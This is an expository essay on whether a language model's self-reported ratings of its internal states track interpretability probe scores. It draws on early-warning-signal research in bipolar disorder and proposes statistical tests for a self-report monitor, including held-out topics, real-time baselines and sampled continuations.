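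*Prospective early warning signals to detect transitions to manic and depressive episodes* (Bos, Schreuder and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 20 people with bipolar disorder, with about 491 observations each. *Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (2022) gives the detailed results. At least one signal came before every episode, but the researchers tested many moods, and autocorrelation rose in almost as many of them when no episode followed (4.3 on average) as before depressive episodes (4.5). In the four patients who had two episodes, the signals before one episode often did not recur before the other. So even hundreds of observations of one patient may not show which signals will come before that patient's next episode.

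A variant of the method uses the signals to predict whether symptoms will rise or fall. It predicted the direction correctly for one man with a history of depression. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* reports that, among 122 young adults, the variant was correct for only a fifth to a quarter and beat chance in just one of two analyses. In *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) conclude that clinical use requires real-time predictions of both whether and when a specific person will change.

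### What a weak association is worth

Martorell and Bianchi report that, within conversations, the probe score before the question explains an average of 1.0% of the variance in the rating, and the score after it explains 8.4%. These figures also describe how well a rating predicts a probe score, because explained variance is the same in both directions. The typical remaining error, as a fraction of the original spread, is the square root of the fraction of variance left unexplained.

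| Variance explained | Spread left | Flagged turns that really are in the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 13% |
| 8.4% | 96% | 21% |
| 54% | 68% | 50% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions and shows how well flagging the tenth of turns with the lowest ratings finds the tenth with the lowest probe scores. When ratings explain 1% of the variance, this is hardly better than picking turns at random. Even if they explained more than half of the variance, half of the flagged turns would not be among those with the lowest probe scores.

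Some combinations of model and state do much better than the 8.4% average. In Llama 8B, the interest rating has an association of 0.88 with the interest probe after the question, but 0.11 before it. A developer could build a monitor on that combination if the monitor had to measure the state after the question.

### A test for a monitor

These studies suggest how a researcher could test whether self-ratings can follow a conversation:

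1. Record a probe score for each reply, and ask for each rating in a copy of the conversation, because the question displaces the state. The score to predict is the reading before the question.
2. Fit the rule that converts ratings into predicted probe scores on one set of conversations, and apply it unchanged to conversations from which no turn was used.
3. In each of these new conversations, compare the error with two simple guesses, the average of the probe scores so far and the latest probe score.
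4. Report the lift and the slope for every conversation, with an estimate of how much the true slopes vary.

Holding out single turns would be too lenient, because a rule fitted to turns 4 and 6 can predict turn 5 from the general level of the conversation. Topics can leak information in the same way. Each of Martorell and Bianchi's 100 topics appears once for every model, so a fair test across models would hold out whole topics. Schessl set conversations aside before the analysis and checked which findings held up in them. In the main comparison, 28.6% of the findings that had passed a test allowing for dependence held up, compared with 9.5% of those that had passed only the pooled test. Both figures are low, so the check is worth running even after a careful analysis.

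The average should also use only earlier turns, because a monitor should only have to beat a guess that someone could have made at that turn. DeMasi and colleagues calculated each person's average over the whole study, which makes the personal guess slightly better than it could be in real time.

Comparing the ratings with the conversation's average probe score is a fair test of whether they follow changes, because ratings that do no better than the average convey only the general level. The comparison is unfair as a test of ranking, because a company without access to the activations doesn't know the average, and the general level is exactly what it wants to learn.

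The slopes in the last step will be very noisy for ten-turn conversations, so the researcher has to report their estimated spread as well. For an alarm, the researcher should also fix the threshold in advance and report hits, false alarms and the number of turns until the alarm, all with the bad state occurring as often as it really does.

### Many continuations from one turn

Strict ergodicity requires the same covariances in every person at every moment. Von Oertzen and colleagues point out that nobody can test this in people, because a test would require observing one person at the same moment many times.

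A researcher with a copy of a language model can directly measure how probe score and rating vary together at one point in a conversation. The researcher can have the model continue the same conversation from the end of turn 5 a thousand times, with different random word choices each time, and record the probe score and rating at turn 6 of each continuation.

Martorell and Bianchi did something similar to check their probes. At 100 turns per model, they had the model write its reply again, once with an instruction to express the high end of a state ("in the happiest way possible") and once with an instruction to express the low end. They then deleted the instruction and read the probe on each new reply. The probe score was higher for the high end in all 32 combinations of model and state, and clearly higher in 31. Asking for a rating after each of these replies would show whether the rating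 follows a change in the reply when the earlier conversation stays the same.

Continuations of the same conversation are independent of each other once their shared opening is fixed, so 85 of them are enough to detect a correlation of 0.30, however strong the autocorrelation between turns. With 100 continuations, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from 0.11 to 0.47.

The continuations do not replace the time series, though. The correlation across continuations at turn 6 can differ from the correlation over time within any one of them. In the drifting process described earlier, for example, the correlation across continuations is zero although both measures rise together over time. To estimate the association over time, a researcher has to run each continuation for several turns, estimate a slope in each and average the slopes. This gives a precise average for conversations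 that begin this way. If the slopes vary more than noise would explain, the opening does not determine the association, and the slope in the original conversation may be far from the average.

The continuations also have to vary enough. If the model chooses its words almost deterministically, a thousand replies will be nearly identical, leaving little variation to correlate. Different user messages would add variation. Martorell and Bianchi had another language model play the user, but a real user who is upset may write things that the model never would.

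### Ranking, following and raising an alarm

To rank finished conversations, a researcher needs only a between-conversation result showing that new conversations with lower average ratings also have lower average probe scores. Topic is a better baseline here than a conversation's own average, which would remove the differences being ranked. If sorting conversations by topic finds the gloomy ones just as well, the ratings add nothing. Martorell and Bianchi's data are not promising even for this use. Across conversations at the same turn, the correlation between the rating and the probe score before the question was 0.13 at turn 1 and 0.08 to 0.09 later. Averages over ten turns contain less noise and might correlate more strongly.

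To track a model's internal state through one conversation using its self-reported ratings, an observer needs to know how the ratings and the state are related in that conversation. Ten turns are too few to estimate this, so the observer has to rely on the average relationship in earlier conversations and on how much the slope varies between them. Sampling continuations could give a better estimate for a few conversations that matter a great deal, such as one in which a model has asked to stop. But this requires access to the model's activations, and an observer who has that access has less need for the ratings.

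An alarm's requirements depend on how long the bad state lasts. If a conversation is bad from start to finish, an alarm with one threshold for all conversations only has to rank them against each other early on, and a good between-conversation result would support using it. That result doesn't help if the state drops suddenly at turn 7 of a pleasant conversation. The alarm then needs a rating that responds within a turn or two and a known rate of false alarms in conversations without such a drop.
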